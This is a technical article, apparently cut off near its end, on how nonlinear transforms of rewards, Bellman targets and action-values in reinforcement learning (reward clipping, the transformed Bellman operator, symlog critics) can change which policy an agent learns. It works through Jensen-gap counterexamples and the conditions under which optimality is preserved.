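# Nonlinear Transformations of Action-Values and the Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning

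## Action-values and the places where a transform can enter

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard model of its situation is the Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward at each step, where the probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. Following a policy from some state produces a stream of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and their discounted sum

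G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

is the return. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since chance may decide the next state, G is a random quantity, and the usual objective is its mean, the expected return.

Many algorithms optimize that objective using action-values. The optimal action-value Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally without planning by taking the action with the highest value in each state. This rule is called the greedy policy.

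The agent has to learn its action-values, usually with a neural network, and they often vary too much in size for the network to learn them well. Designers therefore train the network on a compressed version, such as the square root or logarithm. Whether the action with the highest compressed value is still the best action depends on where in the calculation the compression happens.

### How an agent learns Q*

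Action-values obey a recursion: the value of an action now is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action next. The Bellman optimality operator T turns this into a procedure. It takes any table of guesses Q and produces a new table,

(TQ)(s,a) = E[ R + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E is the mean over everything random. Q* is the only table that T leaves unchanged, its only fixed point.

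Applying T repeatedly leads to Q* from any starting table. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, neither taking the maximum over actions nor averaging over next states can raise the largest difference above d, and the discount then shrinks it to at most γd. An operator that shrinks differences in this way is called a contraction. Because T leaves Q* unchanged, the same argument applied to Q* and any other table shows that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 1% of its initial size.

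Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, have a two-state example that is small enough to work through by hand. In the first state the agent can eat cake, for a reward of 1, or abstain, for nothing. Abstaining leaves it where it is. Eating sends it, with probability ½, to a bad state that it can never leave and whose value is −2(1+ε)/γ for some small positive ε. Put γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and the bad state is worth about −2.44. Abstaining forever earns 0. Eating once and abstaining ever after is worth

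1 + 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × −2.44) = −0.1.

So Q* is 0 for abstaining and −0.1 for eating, and the greedy policy abstains. The difference between the best and second-best action in a state is the action gap, here 0.1. An estimation error slightly larger than 0.1 is enough to make eating look best, and an agent that eats at every opportunity ends up with about −0.18.

In the example, the iteration starts from a table of zeros, and the bad state gives a reward of about −0.24 per step. Eating ranks first for six rounds because the long-run penalty has not yet propagated back to the first state. Abstaining ranks first from the seventh round on.

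An agent that does not know the probabilities cannot compute the mean in T. Q-learning, the classic algorithm for this case, uses samples instead. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, the agent forms a target

U = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards it:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α U.

Once the other estimates are right, the target for eating cake is either 1 or −1.2, each half of the time. The estimate settles near −0.1 only because the update averages many targets, and the step size α has to shrink over time for it to settle exactly.

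Q-learning has long been known to converge to Q*, but the proofs are delicate. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gave the first machine-checked proof for samples drawn from a running Markov chain, using the proof assistant Lean. The theorem covers finite MDPs and requires the agent to collect its data with a fixed policy under which every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other and the process does not lock into a regular cycle. The step size at time t is 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, a range Zhang attributes to the proof technique. For independent samples, any positive step sizes work if their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

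Q-learning converges to a mean of targets, so if the agent applies a function to each target U before the update, it learns a mean of the transformed targets.

### Jensen's inequality and the certainty equivalent

Let h be a strictly increasing function, one that always assigns a larger output to a larger input. Suppose also that h is concave, meaning that it flattens out as its input grows, as a square root does. Jensen's inequality then states that the mean of the transformed values is at most the transform of the mean. For a random quantity X,

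E[h(X)] ≤ h(E[X]).

For a convex h, which steepens instead, the inequality reverses. The two sides are equal when X is constant or h is a straight line over the range of X.

A mean of transformed values is hard to interpret in its own units, so it helps to convert it back. The certainty equivalent of X under h is

CE(X) = h⁻¹( E[h(X)] ),

the sure amount that h ranks level with the gamble. The name has just this origin, as *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) explains: the utility of the sure amount equals the expected utility of the gamble. The Jensen gap is what the conversion loses, E[X] − CE(X). It is never negative when h is concave.

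A lottery from *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview of the field, shows how large the Jensen gap can be. One option pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The other pays 50 for certain. Both have mean 50, and most people take the sure 50. The running example will be h(x) = √(x+1) − 1, which maps 1,000 to 30.6 and 0 to 0. The lottery's transformed mean is therefore 1.53, which converts back to a certainty equivalent of 5.41, so the Jensen gap is about 44.6. An agent that maximizes the average of h would take a sure 6 over the lottery, which makes it much more cautious than most people.

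### Why designers compress values

Atari 2600 games are commonly used to test reinforcement learning, but their scoring scales differ. Point values can also vary widely within a single game. In Ms. Pac-Man, a small pellet is worth 10 points and a moving banana as much as 5,000 (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022, *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*).

A table can store such numbers without difficulty, but they cause problems under function approximation, where a model with shared parameters, such as a neural network, replaces the table and an update for one state changes the estimates for others. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how target size affects training by ordinary gradient descent. Doubling the size of the targets doubles both the errors and the weights in the network's last layer. Updates to the lower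 layers depend on the product of the two, so they quadruple. In the paper's measurements on 57 Atari games with raw rewards, the typical gradient size differed between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single step size can suit all of them.

The earliest remedy was to replace every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, leaving zeros unchanged. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used it to train the deep Q-network (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a neural network that took screen images as input. This made it possible to use one learning rate for all the games, but the paper acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Later versions clipped rewards to the interval [−1, 1], which has the same effect when every reward is a whole number.

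Clipping rewards can change which policies are optimal. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single-throw game of bowling, where the reward is the number of pins that fall. After clipping, ten pins are worth no more than one, so any policy that is sure to hit at least one pin is optimal. Now suppose one throw always knocks down exactly one pin, and another knocks down all ten with probability 0.9 and misses otherwise. Their expected scores are 1 and 9, but their expected clipped scores are 1 and 0.9, so the agent learns to prefer the first throw.

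In longer games, a clipped agent maximises how often it receives rewards and ignores how large they are. van Hasselt and colleagues found that in Ms. Pac-Man a clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while an unclipped one learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, however, the clipped agent scored more in the long run. It shot at anything that moved, while the unclipped agent went straight for the mothership, which gives a large reward and ends the level. They attribute this to the discount factor of γ = 0.99, which limited both agents to a horizon of a dozen or so seconds, so even the unclipped objective was not quite the game's score. A wrong objective can lead to a higher score than a nearly right one by luck, so results like this are weak evidence that clipping is harmless.

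Van Hasselt and colleagues' remedy, Pop-Art, subtracts a running mean from the targets and divides by a running estimate of their spread. This is a straight-line transform, so the gap in Jensen's inequality is zero. Pop-Art brought typical gradient sizes across games to within two orders of magnitude of each other. The agent did at least as well as with clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score was +0.4%, but a few large gains raised the mean to +34%.

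A straight line cannot bring 10 and 5,000 closer together in proportion within a single game, and a curve can. Pohlen and colleagues therefore left the rewards alone and compressed the action-values with

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z|+1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01.

The small linear term keeps the inverse of h from becoming too steep. For positive values, the rest of h is the running example, √(z+1) − 1, which sends 10 to 2.3 and 5,000 to 69.7, reducing a ratio of 500 to about 30. *Agent57* (2020), which describes a later Atari agent, uses a function of the same kind and gives the same reason, that the squashed values are easier for a network to approximate.

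Unlike clipping, this h is strictly increasing, so it keeps different values distinct and in the same order. This does not guarantee that the best action stays the same.

### Four operations under one name

Policy invariance means that the greedy policy after a transform is still optimal for the original expected return. Whether a given h has this property can depend on which of four calculations "applying h to the values" refers to.

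| Where h enters | What the agent ranks actions by |
| --- | --- |
| The finished action-values | h(Q*(s,a)) |
| Each reward | the best achievable E[ h(R₁) + γh(R₂) + γ²h(R₃) + … ] |
| Each target, inside the learning loop | the solution of Q(s,a) = E[ h( R + γ max_a′ h⁻¹(Q(s′,a′)) ) ] |
| The whole return | the best achievable E[ h( R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ) ] |

The third row is the method of Pohlen and colleagues. The agent stores compressed values, expands the next state's value with h⁻¹, adds the reward, and compresses the sum again before averaging. This update is the transformed Bellman operator, T_h. The fourth row is what economists call the expected utility of the return.

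van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, draw similar lines. They distinguish functions of the reward, functions of the next state's value, and functions of the target as a whole, and they treat the method of Pohlen and colleagues as a case of the last. The finished values and the whole return lie outside that scheme, since neither gives a step-by-step update of the kind they study.

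The four rows are easy to confuse, partly because they agree in the simplest cases. If an episode consists of a single reward and h(0) = 0, the last three rows all reduce to E[h(R)]. If the reward is also deterministic, the first row does too. The rows can differ when rewards accumulate over several steps or outcomes are random.

### Applying h to a finished Q*

Applying a strictly increasing function h to a finished table of action-values Q leaves the greedy policy unchanged. Let x and y be the values of two actions in the same state. Because h is strictly increasing, h(x) > h(y) exactly when x > y, so the actions keep their order and any ties remain. This holds even when the environment is random, because all the averaging happens before h is applied. It also holds for any Q, whether or not its values are accurate.

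The transform can differ from state to state. The greedy policy compares actions only within a state, so a designer could take square roots in one state and cubes in the next without changing any decisions. But the same function must apply to all actions in a given state. With values 4 and 10, compressing only the second gives 4 and 2.3, which reverses their order. The function must also be strictly increasing. Clipping at 1 maps both 4 and 10 to 1, so the actions tie. A strictly decreasing function reverses the order, so the agent must invert it before choosing. Fatemi and Tavakoli allow such functions, and their algorithm does this inversion.

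However, the transform preserves only the order of individual actions. In a state with three actions worth 0, 4 and 10, h(x) = √(x+1) − 1 changes the values to 0, 1.24 and 2.32, so the third action is still best. But the order of two non-greedy policies can change. A policy that chooses between the actions worth 0 and 10 with equal probability has an expected return of 5, which is higher than the 4 from always taking the middle action. After the transform, its average is 1.16, which is lower than 1.24. The order reverses because h is concave, and Jensen's inequality applies to the agent's random choice of action just as it does to randomness in the environment.

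An agent that computes Q* and acts greedily never has to make that comparison, but many practical procedures do. A designer may want to choose between two exploration schemes, or between two policies that must both keep some randomness. The same arithmetic applies when someone scores policies over several starting states. Suppose one policy is worth 0 from one start and 10 from another, with both starts equally likely, while a second policy is worth 4 from both. The first policy has the higher average value, but the second has the higher average of h. The choice of scale stops mattering only when a single policy is best from every state, as the optimal policy is.

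Softmax policies are even more sensitive, because they respond to the differences between values and not just to their order. They give each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where β > 0 sets how strongly the agent favours high values. With β = 1 and values 0, 4 and 10, the agent takes the best action 99.7% of the time. Applying h to the values first lowers this to 69.5%, with 23.6% going to the middle action and 6.9% to the worst. The expected return drops from 9.98 to 7.90, although the ranking of the actions has not changed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that adding a constant to every value is the only change that preserves softmax probabilities. Multiplying by a constant alters them, but a designer can compensate by adjusting β. No single β can compensate for a nonlinear transform like h, because h compresses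 some differences more than others.

The action gap changes for the same reason. A gap of 6 shrinks to 1.08 between values of 4 and 10, but to 0.09 between 1,000 and 1,006. Neither reduction matters with an exact table, but a network with errors of around 0.1 could rank the wrong action first in the second case.

### Applying h to each reward

Clipping transforms the rewards, and it can change the optimal policy by making different rewards equal. A strictly increasing h keeps different rewards distinct, but applying it to the rewards can still change the optimal policy, even in a deterministic environment.

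Suppose one path gives rewards of 4 and then 4, and another gives 9 and then 0. Without discounting, the second path is better, with a return of 9 against 8. Applying h(x) = √(x+1) − 1 to each reward changes the returns to 2.47 for the first path and 2.16 for the second, so the agent takes the worse path. With discounting, it still does so for every γ above about 0.75.

This happens because h transforms each reward before the sum. Under any concave h with h(0) = 0, two rewards of 4 count for at least as much as one reward of 8, and usually more, so the agent comes to prefer many small rewards to a few large ones. Reward clipping is the extreme case, where only the number of rewards matters.

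Transforming rewards can also change the best choice when each path has only one reward, because of discounting. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 now has a discounted value of 10, and a reward of 16 four steps later has a discounted value of 10.5, so waiting is better. Applying h to each reward changes these values to 2.32 and 2.05, so the agent takes the 10. This happens because h shrinks the ratio between the rewards but leaves the discount unchanged.

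This interaction with delay is useful for deliberately changing how the agent values delayed rewards. People often prefer one dollar now to two dollars next week, but prefer two dollars in twenty weeks to one dollar in nineteen. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt for some constant k > 0, can produce this reversal, but exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, cannot. In their 2019 paper, van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a suitable function of the reward, combined with exponential discounting, reproduces the hyperbolic preference between a fixed immediate reward and a later one, for episodes that contain a single reward at the end. The function grows exponentially with the reward, so it is convex, unlike a square root. They add that its predictions differ from those of the hyperbolic model when rewards are frequent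 or random.

None of this makes learning unstable. van Hasselt and colleagues point out that all the standard convergence results still hold for transformed rewards if the transform is bounded. The agent faces an ordinary MDP with different rewards and solves it correctly. A learning curve will not show that the agent has solved the wrong problem unless someone also plots the original score.

Among continuous functions h of the reward, only multiplication by a positive constant is safe in every MDP. In a version of the two-path example without discounting, one path gives rewards a and then b, and the other gives a + b and then 0. The paths tie, but unless h(a) + h(b) equals h(a + b) + h(0), one of them has a higher total after the transform. Because h is continuous, a small enough bonus on the other path makes that path truly better without changing the agent's choice. The equality can hold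 for all a and b only if h is a straight line. If episodes can end at different times, the line must also pass through zero. For example, stopping now with a reward of 1 is better than taking a two-step path with rewards of 0 and then 0.5, but adding 1 to every reward changes the totals to 2 and 2.5, because the longer path receives the extra 1 twice.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) covers a much more general case, in which the new reward can depend on the state and action as well as on the size of the old reward. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation, as the paper defines it, keeps the order of single rewards and sends zero to zero. The running example h is one. The paper studies when a change of reward keeps the ranking of whole stretches of behaviour by their return. Positive scaling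 always keeps it. Apart from changes to transitions that can never happen, only zero-preserving monotonic transformations can keep it, and whether a particular one does depends on the MDP.

Optimal policies tolerate more than the ranking does, provided the change takes account of the states. The best-known example is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, equal to zero in terminal states, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs, and all that remains is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every action available there loses the same amount, so no comparison between them changes. Skalse and colleagues go further and describe exactly which new rewards keep the optimal policies of the old ones. There must be some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

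E[ R_new + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the originally optimal actions and for no others. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value of each state. The transition probabilities enter through the mean, so nobody can check this condition by looking at the shape of h alone.

A nonlinear h applied to the rewards can still preserve the optimal policy in a particular environment. The simplest case is when every non-zero reward has the same size and sign. An h with h(0) = 0 then multiplies all rewards by the same constant, whatever its shape elsewhere. If rewards of the same size occur with both signs, h must also treat gains and losses symmetrically, as the function of Pohlen and colleagues does. In Pong, for example, each point is worth +1 or −1, so such an h preserves the optimal policy, and so does clipping.

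## The transformed Bellman operator and its counterexamples

The transformed Bellman operator of Pohlen and colleagues adds up rewards at their true size and compresses only the stored values. It takes a table Q of compressed values and returns

(T_h Q)(s,a) = E[ h( R + γ max_a′ h⁻¹(Q(s′,a′)) ) ],

where h is their full function, sign(x)(√(|x|+1) − 1) + 0.01x, rather than the simpler running example.

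For example, suppose the best action in the next state has a stored value of 2.42, the reward is 3 and γ = 0.9. The agent expands 2.42 with h⁻¹ to get 10, then forms the ordinary target, 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. It compresses this target to h(12) = 2.73 and moves its stored estimate towards that number. Because the agent adds rewards on the original scale, two rewards of 4 count for exactly as much as one reward of 8, so the two-path counterexample to transformed rewards does not apply here.

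The agent needs h⁻¹ at every update, and this h has an exact formula for it:

h⁻¹(y) = sign(y)( ((√(1 + 4ε(|y| + 1 + ε)) − 1) / 2ε)² − 1 ), with ε = 0.01.

When the true value is about one million, an error of 0.1 in the stored value becomes an error of about 9.5 after the inverse transform. Without the linear term, the error would be about 200.

### The proof for deterministic environments

Pohlen and colleagues prove that if h is strictly increasing and rewards and transitions are deterministic, the fixed point of T_h is h(Q*). The greedy policy with respect to this fixed point is then optimal, because h preserves the order of the action-values.

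1. h(Q*) = h(TQ*), because T leaves Q* unchanged.
2. h(TQ*) = h(T(h⁻¹(h(Q*)))), because compressing a value and expanding it again gives back the same value. This uses the fact that a strictly increasing function has an inverse.
3. h(T(h⁻¹(h(Q*)))) = T_h(h(Q*)). **This is the step that needs determinism.**

To see why, write out both sides of line 3 for a single state and action. The left side is

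h( E[ R + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ] )

and the right side is

E[ h( R + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ) ].

They differ only in the order of h and E. If an action always leads to the same reward and next state, the expression in the brackets is constant, so it equals its mean and the order makes no difference. If the expression varies, the two orders give the two sides of Jensen's inequality.

The proposition also claims that applying T_h again and again leads to h(Q*) from any starting table. The published proof shows only that h(Q*) is a fixed point, but the rest follows easily. In a deterministic MDP, applying T_h amounts to expanding the table, applying T and compressing the result. When the agent does this twice, the compression at the end of the first round cancels against the expansion at the start of the second. So k rounds of T_h amount to one expansion, k rounds of T and one compression. The rounds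 of T lead to Q*, and since this h is continuous, the compressed table approaches h(Q*). The argument works for every γ below 1, however steep h⁻¹ is. (In random environments, convergence itself needs further conditions on h and γ.)

When h only multiplies by a positive constant, the fixed point is still h(Q*) in a random environment, because scaling before or after taking a mean gives the same result. Pohlen and colleagues prove this case too. For a curved h in a random environment, they warn in their appendix that the fixed point "might not be" h(Q*), but they give no example.

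### A sure 4 against an even chance of 10

One example has a single state and two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 4, and the second gives 10 or 0, each with probability ½. Both actions end the episode, so the target is just the reward.

| Action | Mean reward | Value under T_h | Certainty equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure 4 | 4 | h(4) = 1.276 | 4 |
| Even chance of 10 or 0 | 5 | ½h(10) + ½h(0) = 1.208 | 3.71 |

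The gamble's mean return is higher by 1, but the agent takes the sure 4 because its learned value is 1.276 and the gamble's is only 1.208. If the agent had instead learned the true means and compressed them afterwards, it would have compared 1.276 with h(5) = 1.499 and correctly chosen the gamble.

More data does not fix this. Each try of the gamble gives a target of either 2.417 or 0, and many such targets average 1.208. After only a few tries, the agent might overrate the gamble by luck and choose correctly, but with unlimited experience it always chooses wrong. Expanding the stored values before choosing does not help either, because it turns 1.276 and 1.208 into 4 and 3.71, which are in the same order.

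The error can be much larger when the payoff is rare. A 1% chance of 200 has a mean of 2 but a certainty equivalent of only 0.32, so the agent prefers a sure 1. If the payoff becomes rarer and larger while the mean stays at 2, the certainty equivalent falls towards 0.04, and only the linear term in h keeps it from falling to zero. An agent of this kind can therefore ignore a rare, large payoff even after finding it and estimating its probability correctly.

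van Hasselt and colleagues describe a close relative of this example in which the curve applies only to the value of the next state. One action leads for certain to a state worth 1. The other leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p, and otherwise ends the episode. Ordinary discounting makes the second action twice as good whatever p is. They replace it with "power discounting", which turns a positive next-state value v into (v+1)^γ − 1. With γ = ½ this is √(v+1) − 1, so the sure action scores 0.41. The gamble scores 0.62 when p = ½ but only 0.13 when p = 0.01. The agent becomes risk averse although nobody has put a preference about risk into its rewards.

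### Losses reverse the error

Because the function h is odd (h(−x) = −h(x)) and concave for gains, it is convex for losses. Changing the sign of every reward in the example therefore reverses the agent's mistake. The agent now chooses between a sure loss of 4 and an even chance of losing 10 or nothing. The sure loss has a stored value of −1.276 and the gamble −1.208, so the agent gambles and loses 5 on average instead of 4.

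When one gamble contains both gains and losses, the two effects can cancel. An even chance of winning or losing 10 has a stored value of exactly 0, which is right. But they cancel like this only when the gamble is symmetric. Suppose an action wins 4 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1, and the alternative is to do nothing. The action loses 6.4 on average. Its stored value is

0.9 × 1.276 − 0.1 × 10.05 = 0.14,

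which is positive, so the agent acts. It treats an action that costs 6.4 on average as though it were a sure gain of about 0.3, because h compresses the one large loss far more than the many small gains. By symmetry, the agent turns down a 10% chance of winning 100 if the other 90% of the time it loses 4, although that gamble gains 6.4 on average.

This agent is therefore too cautious about gains and too reckless about losses, and it gives too little weight to rare extreme outcomes in both directions. The recklessness is the worse problem for a designer worried about rare disasters.

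### Errors where nothing is random

The agent can also go wrong in states where its choice involves no chance. Suppose we add a state before the original example, where the agent can either take a sure 4.5 and stop or move on to the choice between the sure 4 and the gamble. Moving on gives no immediate reward, and γ = 1.

Moving on is worth 5, because an optimal agent would then take the gamble. But this agent has learned that the later state is worth 4, which it stores as 1.276. To value moving on, it expands 1.276 to 4, adds a reward of zero and compresses the sum back to 1.276. The sure 4.5 has a stored value of h(4.5) = 1.390, so the agent takes it and gives up 0.5. Both actions in the earlier state have deterministic rewards and next states, so T_h adds no error at that step and only passes back the error from the later state.

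The agent can make a mistake in the earlier state even if its later choice is correct. If the sure 4 becomes a sure 3, the agent correctly picks the gamble in the later state, since 3.71 is more than 3. In the earlier state, it still compares 4.5 with 3.71 and stops too soon. Someone who checked the agent's decisions only in states with random outcomes would miss this mistake.

Over deterministic steps, only discounting shrinks the error. With the common setting γ = 0.99, about 37% of it remains after 100 steps. Pohlen and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999, which leaves about 90%. They wanted a long planning horizon for games with distant rewards, but it also carries these errors further back.

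### Lindenberg's proposition

One example with one choice of h leaves open whether another choice would avoid the problem. This question had some practical importance by 2022, because several of the strongest game-playing agents, including R2D2, MuZero and Agent57, had adopted the method. Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2022) prove in *Conjugated Discrete Distributions for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that for every h that is invertible, strictly increasing, odd and strictly concave for positive inputs, there is a finite MDP in which the fixed point of T_h does not give an optimal policy. This is their Proposition 3.1 (Proposition 1 in the published conference version).

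The proof in Lindenberg and colleagues' appendix constructs the MDP. It has one state in which the agent acts. Action a leads to one of two terminal states with equal probability, with a reward of 0 in one and R > 0 in the other. Action b leads to a single terminal state with a reward r, chosen so that

h⁻¹( h(R)/2 ) < r < R/2.

The lower end of this range is the certainty equivalent of action a, and the upper end is its mean. Since h is strictly concave and h(0) = 0, the certainty equivalent is strictly below the mean by Jensen's inequality, so a suitable r always exists. Action a is better because R/2 is greater than r, but T_h ranks b first because r is greater than the certainty equivalent. For R = 10, the range is 3.71 to 5, which includes the sure 4.

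The argument needs few assumptions. The episode ends after one action, so the result holds for any discount factor γ. Oddness matters only because it makes h(0) equal to zero. However, the proposition shows only that a counterexample MDP exists, not how often real tasks contain choices that fall inside the range.

The width of the range depends on the size of the rewards. The following table shows this for a reward that is R or 0 with equal probability, using the h of Pohlen and colleagues.

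| R | Mean | Certainty equivalent | Share of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.71 | 74% |
| 100 | 50 | 31.6 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 325 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,847 | 77% |

Close to zero, h is nearly straight, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral. The distortion, as a share of the mean, is largest when rewards are in the hundreds. For much larger rewards, the agent becomes more neutral again because the linear term accounts for most of the slope of h (more than half beyond a value of 2,499).

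An odd consequence of using T_h is that the agent's choices depend on the units of the reward. Dividing every reward by ten does not change which actions ordinary Q-learning chooses, but it can change the choice under T_h. Offered a sure 4 or an even chance of 10, the agent takes the sure 4. When these become a sure 0.4 and an even chance of 1, it correctly switches to the gamble, which it values as highly as a sure 0.458.

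### Logarithms and newer agents

A sharper curve gives a larger error. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) use the same kind of update with a logarithm, c ln(x + γᵏ) + d. The offset γᵏ sets the smallest value the agent can still represent accurately. If the offset is 0.01, the even chance of 10 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of only 0.31, because the logarithm penalizes an outcome of zero heavily. They present this version for deterministic environments, warn that averaging logarithms of random samples gives an underestimate, and change the algorithm for random environments.

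The same pattern appears in *Horizon Imagination* (2026), which trains an agent inside a learned model of its environment. The agent's critic, the network that estimates the value of each state, learns by squared error to predict the symlog of the return, where symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1). The agent inverts symlog to recover a value in the original units. Squared error trains the critic to predict the mean symlog, so wherever returns vary, the recovered value is a certainty equivalent under the logarithm. For the even chance of 10 or nothing, it is 2.32. This probably does less harm than in Q-learning because the critic values states and does not rank actions directly, but its estimates also enter the targets for earlier states. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which popularized symlog, uses a different loss for quantities such as returns because they may be random.

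Disco103 is a learning rule that another algorithm discovered by automated search. Luo (2026) explains in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that the rule's value estimate uses the h of Pohlen and colleagues with 0.001 in place of 0.01. The network assigns probabilities to 601 fixed points on the compressed scale, and the agent averages the points and applies h⁻¹ to the average. Luo shows that this recovers any single target within the range of the points exactly, and that the result depends on inverting after averaging. But when targets for the same state vary, inverting after averaging returns their certainty equivalent, which for 10 or nothing is about 3.66. Disco103 trains its policy separately from its value estimate, so this bias does not necessarily affect its actions in the same way.

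### When the gap changes a decision

Fatemi and Tavakoli attribute wrong choices to value errors that differ between actions, rather than to underestimation itself. They compare the fixed point of the transformed update, converted back to the original units, with an ordinary Bellman target computed from the same later values. The converted values are too low if h is concave and too high if h is convex. The size of the error is the Jensen gap, which depends on the action because each action has its own distribution of outcomes. If every action in a state had the same gap, all their values would shift by the same amount and the agent's choice there would not change.

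This can be turned into an exact test. Let a be the action with the higher mean target in some state and b another action. The agent ranks actions by their mean minus their Jensen gap, so it prefers b exactly when

gap(a) − gap(b) > mean(a) − mean(b).

In the basic example, the gamble has a gap of 5 − 3.71 = 1.29 and the sure 4 has none. The difference in gaps, 1.29, is larger than the difference in means, 1, so the agent wrongly prefers the sure 4. If we add risk to the worse action by replacing the sure 4 with an even chance of 8 or nothing, its mean is still 4, but its certainty equivalent is 3.04 and its gap is 0.96. The gaps then differ by only 0.33, less than the difference in means, so the agent correctly prefers the chance of 10.

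The test also shows that when all outcomes are gains and the better action is less risky, the transform increases that action's advantage. For example, a sure 6 beats an even chance of 10 or 0 by 1 on the original scale and by 2.29 in certainty equivalents. The agent can choose the wrong action only when the better action also has the larger gap between its expected value and its certainty equivalent.

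Equal gaps preserve the correct choice only in the state where they occur. They still lower that state's value, so an agent choosing one step earlier between that state and a sure payment can choose wrongly, as in the example with the sure 4.5. If all targets are gains, these errors cannot cancel out across steps. Let Q° be the learned values converted to the original units. For a concave h, Fatemi and Tavakoli's inequality gives Q° ≤ TQ° in every entry. Raising the entries of a table never lowers the output of T, so applying T repeatedly gives Q° ≤ TQ° ≤ T²Q° ≤ …, which converges to Q*. Every learned value is therefore at or below the true one. This guarantee fails for the odd h of Pohlen and colleagues once some targets are losses, because overestimates from losses can offset underestimates from gains.

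### Estimating the size of the gap

For small risks there is a simple formula for the Jensen gap. Let the target X have mean μ and variance σ², and expand h around μ:

h(X) ≈ h(μ) + h′(μ)(X − μ) + ½h″(μ)(X − μ)².

Taking means removes the middle term, because X − μ is zero on average, and leaves

E[h(X)] ≈ h(μ) + ½h″(μ)σ².

The certainty equivalent is μ − J, where J is the gap. For small J, h(μ − J) ≈ h(μ) − J h′(μ). By definition this equals E[h(X)], so

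J ≈ −½ (h″(μ)/h′(μ)) σ².

The ratio −h″/h′ measures how sharply h bends relative to its slope, and economists use it as a measure of aversion to risk.

A second estimate of the same quantity starts from the compressed scale. Let Y = h(X) be the compressed target and g = h⁻¹. The gap is then E[g(Y)] − g(E[Y]), and the same kind of expansion gives the estimate ½g″(E[Y]) × Var(Y). *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) derives this expression for a different problem, the bias from forecasting transformed proportions and converting the results back.

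The two estimates are not equally good. The table compares them with the exact gap for three even gambles, all with mean 5.

| Outcomes | Exact gap | −½(h″/h′)σ² | ½g″ × Var(Y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 or 6 | 0.0400 | 0.0397 | 0.0400 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.384 | 0.357 | 0.384 |
| 0 or 10 | 1.286 | 0.993 | 1.285 |

For the largest gamble, the small-risk formula underestimates the Jensen gap by 23%. It gives a certainty equivalent of 5 − 0.993 = 4.007, just above the sure 4, and so wrongly predicts that the agent will choose correctly. The estimate from the compressed scale is much more accurate because g is almost quadratic, and a quadratic has no higher-order terms to neglect. Without the 0.01x in h, g would be exactly quadratic and the Jensen gap would equal the variance of √(X+1).

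Replacing the curvature at the mean with the greatest curvature anywhere in the range of outcomes gives a guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall. *TraCeS* (2025), a paper on learning which steps of a run violated a safety constraint, uses this method to bound the Jensen gap of a logarithm. On the compressed scale, where the shortfall is h(μ) − E[h(X)], the bound for the chance of 10 or nothing is 3.1. The actual shortfall is 0.29, so the bound is too loose to settle a close decision.

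For gains, the small-risk formula with the h of Pohlen and colleagues works out to

J ≈ σ² / ( 4(μ+1)(1 + 0.02√(μ+1)) ).

The gap grows with the variance and shrinks as the mean rises. For an even chance of 5 more or 5 less, the gap is 1.29 when the mean is 5, but only about 0.004 when the mean is 1,000. Even a good deal of small-scale randomness can therefore leave the agent's choices much the same in a game where it already expects a high score. The danger arises when the outcome of a single action varies by about as much as the whole return, as with a move that either wins a large bonus or ends the game.

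## When the optimal policy is preserved

Lindenberg's proposition rules out only those functions h that are odd and strictly concave for gains. However, no nonlinear h preserves the optimal policy in every environment, even one that bends first one way and then the other, although a nonlinear h may preserve it in a particular environment.

### Only straight lines are safe everywhere

Let h be continuous and strictly increasing on an interval I. The greedy policy at the fixed point of T_h is optimal in every finite MDP whose returns all lie in I if and only if h is affine on I, that is, h(x) = ax + b with a > 0.

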